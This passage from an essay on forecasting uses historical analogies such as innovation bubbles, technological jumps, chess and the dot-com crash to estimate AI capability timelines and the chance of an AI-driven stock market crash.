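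A looser definition gives a high base rate. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, by Alina Sorescu and three colleagues, covers 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000 and counts as a bubble any rapid rise and later decline in the shares of the companies behind an innovation. About 73% of the innovations, or about 37, had bubbles, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). The same calculation that gave a range of 16% to 99% for one case gives 59% to 83% here. The bubbles were also larger for innovations that the public had heard more about, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, and few innovations have had more publicity than AI.

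The 73% figure applies to innovations that turned out to be important, so it can't show what happens to the shares of companies whose inventions fail. It also concerns individual companies, and the base rate for whole stock markets is much lower. PBS's *With market bubbles what goes up doesn't always come down* describes research by the finance professor William Goetzmann. He found that a crash was more likely after a boom, but that the great majority of markets that doubled in a year didn't go on to lose those gains in a crash. A forecaster can therefore expect some AI companies' shares to collapse without expecting the same of a pension fund that owns the whole market.

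### Sudden jumps in other technologies

For chess, the matching question is how often technologies jump ahead. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in its study of chess ratings. It also looked for jumps in 37 trends. Both studies measured a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 at once, that would be a 100-year jump.

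*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, and five more that brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, is among the most extreme. Messages had previously crossed the ocean by ship, and *AI Impacts*, a forum collection of the results, puts the cable's gain in speed at 2,085 years of progress. The cable failed within weeks. For penicillin, by contrast, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

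Ten very large jumps occurred in 37 trends, some of them centuries long, so such jumps are possible but uncommon. The true frequency is probably lower, because the researchers mostly chose trends in which they expected to find jumps. AI Impacts (2015) therefore recommends treating the result as a loose upper bound, and warns that the data probably contain many small errors.

These results are evidence against the view that AI's underlying abilities will improve suddenly, but not against Jones's argument, which requires only steady progress.

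### An experiment on forecasting from analogies

In "Structured Analogies for Forecasting" (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people forecast better when they use analogies in a disciplined way. They gave experts descriptions of eight conflicts, including industrial disputes and a takeover battle, and asked which of several possible decisions the parties had made. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than guessing.

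Other experts followed a procedure in which they listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. The researchers then used a rule to turn those answers into a forecast, so the experts couldn't override it with their own judgment. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together didn't improve accuracy.

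The gain from 32% to 46% is good evidence that the procedure helps with such conflicts. Experts who knew several close cases from experience were right only 60% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret, because these experts probably knew more about that kind of dispute in general and might have done better by any method.

I expect the same procedure to work much less well for technology. Industrial disputes are common, usually end within months, and have outcomes that fit on a short list. Technological revolutions are rare and last for decades, so almost nobody has direct experience of two, and the hard questions are when changes will come and how large they will be. Goldfarb and Kirsch similarly argue that investors' analogies rarely lead to accurate valuations unless the cases are close. Listing several cases and rating their similarity before looking at the outcomes still seems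 worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort.

### What a single case is good for

One case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. Cisco's crash likewise disproves the claim that a profitable company with a real product can't lose most of its value. Both refutations hold no matter how unusual Deep Blue and Cisco were.

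People can also use past cases to decide what to examine. Lucent's loans to its customers are a reason to read Nvidia's agreements with OpenAI closely, which will be useful whether or not it reveals a problem. The journalist Derek Thompson made a similar check in March 2026. In Perez's account of bubbles, companies build too fast and revenue arrives too late. Thompson found that AI revenue was surging along with spending, and he became less confident that AI was a bubble.

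Past cases can also suggest outcomes that a forecaster would not have thought of. Few people would guess that a company could forecast demand correctly and still go bankrupt, as Global Crossing did. EconoFact uses the histories of canals, railways and the internet to identify several ways the AI boom could disappoint. One is a shakeout in which the technology and the industry prosper but early leaders fall behind, as Netscape and MySpace did.

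A conditional question sometimes has many more past cases to draw on than the original question. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman asks what would happen if AI were a bubble and it burst, leaving aside whether it is one. Economies have been through burst bubbles for well over a century, and he concludes that a recession would be almost certain and the recovery slow. "Almost certain" may be too confident, but he has far more than two cases to work from.

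### Testing an analogy

A forecaster can check most claims of this kind in a few steps:

1. State the claim with a quantity and a date, so that it can turn out wrong.
2. Choose a reference class before looking at how its members turned out, and find the base rate. If two classes seem reasonable, use both.
3. Explain what caused the outcome in the past case, and check whether the same cause is present now.
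4. Look for differences that would break the connection.
5. Adjust the base rate modestly, counting related resemblances once.
6. Compare the answer with direct evidence about AI, and prefer that evidence where it is good.

Chess can serve as an analogy for the claim that AI will match or beat professionals on at least half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028. The best natural reference class for this claim is earlier AI tests on which scores had begun to climb, and on several of these, including the MATH problems and ARC-AGI-3, scores passed 50% soon afterwards. Computers overtook people at chess because they improved steadily against a fixed opponent, and the human work in the index is also fixed. The main difference is that the projects require many skills at once and computers can't grade them, so AI companies can't train for them as easily.

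The direct evidence is a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in roughly a year. The odds rose sevenfold, from 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5.3, and would have to rise about fivefold more to be even. AI would reach even odds in late 2027 at the same pace, or in the second half of 2028 at half that pace. Two data points can't establish a pace, and AI may fail at the hardest projects for a long time, but the claim seems somewhat more likely than not. The forecast uses chess only for the shape of the curve and takes the speed from AI's own results, which would support much the same forecast without the chess case.

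One claim the dot-com analogy might support is that the Nasdaq will fall to half its October 2026 record by the end of 2028. The index has fallen by at least a fifth roughly 14 times since 1971, and in three of those cases, 1973–74, 2000–02 and 2007–09, it fell by at least half. That gives a base rate of about 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. This may be slightly too high, because it counts only falls of at least a fifth, and by early December the index had not clearly fallen that far.

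The cause to check is companies' dependence on money that can disappear. OpenAI's commitments and the deals between suppliers and customers both show this dependence now, so they should count together as one resemblance. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for that resemblance raises the probability from 20% to 27%. But technology shares were much cheaper relative to earnings than in 2000, and AI companies have far more paying customers than the telecom companies had. If those differences together justify an equal adjustment in the other direction, the probability returns to 20%.

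Some differences are worrying. In The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*, Aswath Damodaran argues that AI companies gain less from growth than ordinary software companies because they pay for more computing each time someone uses their product. He compares them to Spotify, which pays for each song its users play, and contrasts it with Netflix, which can spread the cost of a film over more subscribers. A forecaster who finds this convincing might use a ratio of 2 for the resemblances and ignore the reassuring differences, which gives a 33% chance of a crash on the scale of 2000. One who counts only the reassuring differences would get 14%. The risk is serious anywhere in that range, but someone who calls such a crash likely needs better evidence than the internet boom.
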